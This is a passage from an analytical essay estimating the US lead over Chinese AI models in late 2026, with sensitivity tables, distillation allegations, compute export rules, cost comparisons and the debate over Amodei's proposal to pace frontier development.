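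The margin of error depends on the spread of the three values, which have a standard deviation of 1.7 months, and on how much error they share. They come from different sets of tests, but some shared error is likely because some tests overlap and developers can train for all the popular kinds. With a correlation of 0.3, which is a guess, the typical error of each estimate is 1.7/√0.7, or 2.0 months. The standard error of their average is then 2.0 × √(1.6/3), or 1.5 months. Multiplying by 1.645 gives a 90 percent margin of 2.4 months either way, or a range of 4.8 to 9.6 months. Three values are too few to measure a spread this precisely, so it is more reasonable to say that China was about seven months behind, and probably between five and ten.

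The formula can't show whether the choice of inputs was right, so it helps to change them one at a time.

| Change | Median |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2 months |
| Average Ihle's public and private ranges (7 months) | 7.0 |
| Count GLM-5.4 as level with Fable 5 on the ECI | 5.6 |
| Assume K3.1 Pro is no better than K3 on the ECI | 8.8 |
| Add Brockman's four months | 6.4 |
| Add Arena's 9.7 months for K3 | 8.1 |
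| Leave out the Intelligence Index | 8.1 |

All these results fall between five and ten months. The two largest changes come from uncertainty about the newest Chinese models. More opinions about the general gap would not resolve that uncertainty. Zhipu had announced GLM-5.4 only four days earlier.

Once Epoch AI has scored K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.4, anyone can find the first public US model to reach the higher of the two scores and count the months from its release to 27 November. A lag of less than five months or more than ten would be a reason to use a wider range next time.

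## What a lead in months does and does not show

A backward lag measures how long ago US models reached the level Chinese models have now. Most arguments that cite it depend on the size of the difference in ability, or on what would happen if one country changed course. If Chinese models were about seven months behind in late November 2026, that alone would not show that China could match the US models of that date by the following summer, or that the US could safely stop improving its models until then.

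### A constant lag with a growing gap

The capability gap behind a lag equals the lag multiplied by how fast the US frontier advanced during those months. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year until about April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year from then until December 2025.

| Period | Frontier speed, points per year (90 percent interval) | Gap for a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
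| Before April 2024 | 8.3 (6 to 11) | 4.9 points (3.5 to 6.4) |
| After April 2024 | 15.5 (13 to 18) | 9.0 points (7.6 to 10.5) |

If a country had stayed exactly seven months behind, its gap would have grown from just under 5 points to 9. On a benchmark with a steep slope of 0.3, the leader's odds of success would have risen from about four times the follower's to about 15 times. To keep the lag constant, the follower would also have had to nearly double its own rate of progress, seven months after the leader did.

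The same problem appears when models are compared by the length of task they can complete. The table uses METR's measurements, as reproduced by Epoch AI, for three Chinese models on their release dates.

| Chinese model | Its task length | Best US model at the time | Backward lag | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B, June 2024 | 2.2 minutes | GPT-4 Turbo, 8.6 minutes | 14.8 months | 6 minutes | 3.8 |
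| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 27 minutes | o1, 39 minutes | 3.0 months | 12 minutes | 1.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 54 minutes | GPT-5, 137 minutes | 8.4 months | 83 minutes | 2.5 |

Between the first row and the last, the lag and the ratio both fell by more than a third, but the difference in minutes grew 13-fold. The later gap would matter more to someone who needs a model to do two hours of work unsupervised. These lags are rough estimates. The interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from 25 to 98 minutes, which would put its lag anywhere from 4 to 12.5 months.

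Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI helps build the next generation of AI. If this doubled the frontier's speed to 31 ECI points a year, a seven-month lag would eventually mean a gap of 18 points. ECI scores up to mid-August show no such jump, though it may be too early to see one.

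### How long China would need alone

Chinese developers learn from US models, so the lag doesn't show how long they would need to reach the same level on their own. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. Distillation is one form of it. A follower can also adopt training methods that others have proven, or wait a few months and buy the same practice environments for much less.

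The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation reduces the US lead. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts from the top US laboratories' advantage in computing power, which is about 16 to 1 even counting what Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, IFP expects that advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation shortens that lead by 6.5 months. ChinaTalk itself estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the US at all.

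The remaining lead of 6.5 months is close to the lag Epoch AI measured. This is encouraging, but it doesn't confirm IFP's split between compute and distillation, because a compute advantage worth ten months and distillation worth three would leave about the same lag. IFP also relies partly on DeepSeek's experiments in which much smaller models learned from R1's answers. A weak model probably gains more from a strong teacher than Moonshot would gain from a model slightly better than its own, so 6.5 months may be too high.

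### What the distillation claims establish

In February 2026, Anthropic said it had identified over 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (Wildeford and Bearman, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot for over 3.4 million (Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*), so DeepSeek's share was tiny. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that OpenAI and Google had also described distillation by Chinese companies.

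In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu among the developers responsible. This count comes from *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. OpenAI has made similar accusations against individuals associated with Moonshot.

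Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. According to Tom's Hardware, several leading Chinese laboratories dispute the importance of distillation. Moonshot's reply is compatible with Anthropic's evidence, because a company can collect another model's answers and still make most of its progress in other ways.

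Other evidence makes a complete denial hard to believe. According to GSMinfo's Ukrainian article *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of US models. Distillation is a normal technique, and the American Allen Institute for AI used it for its open models, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. CNAS reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary.

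The number of exchanges doesn't show how many months they saved. If we assume an average of 10,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges would contain 160 billion tokens, about 1 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. They would add little to a model's general knowledge, but they could be a very large supply of worked examples of using tools or fixing software.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) takes roughly this view. It describes outputs from frontier models as an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that models distilled without permission only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but no longer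 holds consistently, and cites the hacking skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1.

### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

In November 2026, Reuters reported that Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One unnamed source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Zhipu hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the source said new US rules on computing power could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

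Moonshot expected its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. Kimi K4 might then not arrive until mid-2027. The company rents the computers it trains on and prefers foreign providers. Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for Kimi K3, according to a report in The Information cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

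The US rule took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for computing arrangements at data centres outside the US that exceed the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, and aims to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot import. Operators that already provided such services have 90 days, until mid-February, to obtain a licence. The rule therefore can't explain why GLM-5.5 was already late in November, although an earlier chip shortage might.

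If every Chinese developer waited 12 months between flagships instead of six, and each flagship was as far behind US models on release as before, the average lag would grow by three months. The real effect should be smaller, because several companies take turns setting the Chinese record and not all of them depend on foreign data centres. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro also raise the Chinese frontier between flagships.

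Different causes of a longer lag would leave different signs:

| Possible cause | Who should slow down most | Where it should show | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less computing power abroad | Companies that rent there, such as Moonshot | Most skills, and especially large new models | Mainly from February 2027 |
| Defences against distillation | Companies that rely on US models' outputs, wherever their chips are | Reasoning that US companies now hide | From about autumn 2026 |
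| Trouble training a larger model | The company attempting it | One late flagship, while updates to older models continue | At any time |
| Faster US progress | No Chinese company | A growing gap while Chinese scores rise at their old speed | When new US models come out |

Zhipu's case fits more than one row. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released on 23 November. A company could struggle with such a jump even if it had enough chips and data.

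DeepSeek would make a useful comparison, since it is moving to Huawei's chips. If Moonshot slows down while DeepSeek doesn't, foreign computing power is the likelier cause. If both slow down, and more on mathematics than on coding, defences against distillation are the likelier cause. Anthropic says its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and OpenAI says testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. But the defences should protect coding skills less because, as ChinaTalk points out, customers who use a model for programming can still see the commands it runs.

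Moonshot's response will make these signs harder to interpret. It has begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead, according to one of Reuters' sources, and is looking for computing power in Europe. The sources may also have reasons to blame Washington for a late model, and Anthropic and OpenAI have reasons to say their defences work.

### Copies, costs and armies

A lag compares each country's best model and doesn't measure how many copies of it a country can run. If both countries had equally good models that needed the same computing power per copy, and used the same share of their computers to run them, the lag would be zero. But with IFP's ratio of 16 to 1, the leading US laboratories could run 16 copies for every Chinese one. If the Chinese model needed half as much computing power for the same work, the ratio would still be 8 to 1. This gap in copies would matter a great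 deal if most research came to depend on large numbers of AI agents. It matters less for the worldwide use of Chinese open-weight models, because companies elsewhere can run those on their own chips.

A Chinese model can be cheaper to use than a similar US model even when China's frontier trails in capability. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, but also found it cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only US model it found that was neither much worse on public tests nor much more expensive per token. It compared the models' average cost on tasks that both solved.

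The developers' prices per million tokens explain part of the range:

| Model | New input | Repeated input, from cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

An agent task that reads 200,000 new tokens, rereads 4.8 million from the cache and writes 100,000 would cost about $0.77 with V4 Pro and $0.96 with GPT-5.4 mini. Summarizing a single 100,000-token document in 2,000 tokens would cost $0.18 with V4 Pro and $0.08 with GPT-5.4 mini. Which model is cheaper therefore depends on the buyer's mix of tasks, as well as on how many tokens each model needs.

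CAISI left PortBench out of the comparison because its cost method could not handle partial credit, and left out ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro slightly beat GPT-5.4 mini on PortBench, so leaving PortBench out does not appear to have favoured DeepSeek.

A low price also doesn't prove that a model is cheap to run. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence describes a "brutal price war" in China and thinks the industry could remain unprofitable until 2030, according to The Business Times. If DeepSeek accepts a small margin or a loss, its customers still save money, but the low price makes its models look more efficient than they are. Lea also expects cheaper Chinese models to gain market share, and they are already closing the gap in user numbers. Chinese models can therefore gain users even if the lag stays the same.

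Military use depends even less on the frontier. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes distillation papers from 2024 to 2026, many by researchers linked to the Chinese army and defence industry. The papers include methods for evading detection. An army that wants a model to sort intelligence reports needs one that is reliable and runs on its own machines, and a seven-month-old model may be good enough. But having the best model a few months early could be decisive for discovering new software flaws. A lag in months also doesn't show how a small advantage in models would become military domination, a question Bauschard (2026) raises in *The Race to What?* because manufacturing, energy and logistics matter too.

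### How much slowing down a lead allows

Amodei wants AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. He calls this pacing, and stresses that it doesn't mean halting training. But Qian quotes him as writing that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If US companies slow down by more than that lead, Amodei expects Chinese projects to pull ahead.

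The arithmetic supports him if Chinese models keep improving at the same rate. Suppose the US leads by 8.4 ECI points, its average lead from January to mid-August 2026, and Chinese models gain 14 points a year, which is also the normal US rate.

| US speed during the slowdown | Time until China draws level | US progress given up by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points a year | 7.2 months | 7.2 months |
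| 7 points a year | 14.4 months | 7.2 months |
| 10.5 points a year | 28.8 months | 7.2 months |

A milder slowdown can last longer, but the US still uses up its lead after giving up the same 7.2 months of progress. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. By his own rule, the lead is too short for that, even if it is ten months, the top of a five-to-ten-month range. His plan therefore needs more than the current lead, and he proposes both trying to coordinate globally and taking measures to slow China down. According to *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he claims these measures could significantly widen the US lead over the next three to five years.

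ChinaTalk disputes the assumption that China would keep its speed. If Chinese developers depend on US models, a slower US frontier gives them less to learn from. Suppose that halving the US speed to 7 points a year lowered the Chinese speed to 10.5. China would then need 28.8 months to catch up instead of 14.4, and the US could give up 14.4 months of progress, which falls within Amodei's year or two. I invented the 10.5 figure for illustration, and nobody has measured how far Chinese progress would slow.

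ChinaTalk also argues that limiting US companies' computing power would shorten the lead less than people expect. IFP equates 16 times the computing power with 13 months, so each halving would shorten the lead by a little over three months. One halving would leave more than half of a seven-month lead, though IFP's conversion may not hold for a sudden cut.

This argument needs a forward lag that includes internal models and allows for China's reaction, so the usual seven-month figure is the wrong one to use. In 2026 the forward lag was often several months longer. If the aim is to finish safety work before anyone builds a critically capable model, the relevant date is when China would reach that level, and public models from every country may still be below it.

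Measuring the lag by public models rather than internal ones could make a policy look like a failure when it isn't. If US companies held each new model back for three more months of safety testing, the public lag would soon shrink by up to three months, even though their internal lead had not. ChinaTalk argues that the internal lead might grow, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to copy.

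### When is a lead long enough?

Qian objects that people in Washington treat no lead as sufficient. Amodei wants to keep it "as large as possible", which doesn't specify how large a lead would make it safe to start slowing down. Qian thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical, because people can always point to another supposed Chinese advantage. On data, for example, she replies that the Chinese language makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, and that Chinese and US laboratories mostly train on the same internet.

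This objection applies more strongly to "get further ahead first" than to Amodei's rule. His rule needs no threshold, because it would permit some slowing now if the lead were seven months and more if it were ten. But in practice nobody knows the lead to within a month or two. A cautious official will use the lowest credible estimate and then subtract something for secret Chinese models, which may leave no room to slow down. To avoid this, supporters of pacing could say in advance which index they will use and how many months of slowing each month of lead would justify.

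President Trump draws the opposite conclusion from the same lead. Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* reports that in September he rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that the US was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. On that view, the lead is the goal, so any slowdown that shrinks it is a loss. More accurate measurements of the lead wouldn't settle this disagreement.

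Amodei's plan also has a tension that the lag can't resolve. Its third step requires cooperation with Beijing, but he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The state-backed Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". If the two countries agreed to slow down together and could check each other's compliance, the length of the US lead would limit them much less.

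### The same lag for and against chip exports

People on both sides of the debate over export controls can use any lag to support their case. Amodei treats a small gap as a sign that the US lead needs more protection, and argues that DeepSeek's success made export controls more important. The Bloomberg Intelligence report of October 2026 also started from a small gap, but presented it as a sign that protection had failed and raised doubts about whether the controls were useful.

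A long lag does not settle whether the US should sell chips to China either. Anthropic sees a lead to protect, but someone who wants to sell chips could argue that a country so far ahead can take the risk.

Judging export controls requires comparing the lag with what it would have been without them. By IFP's conversion, controls that halved China's computing power would lengthen the lag by about three months, before accounting for any distillation. Controls would lengthen it less if Chinese companies could avoid them by renting computing power abroad. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with the help of foreign data centres, so the lag in the summer of 2026 is poor evidence about the effect of strict controls.

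Chip rules also take time to affect the frontier. A model released today depends on the chips its developer could use over the preceding months or years, so today's backward lag mostly shows the effect of older rules. Deciding on exports in 2027 requires forecasting the forward lag with and without the extra chips, and the difference has to be large enough to justify the lost sales.
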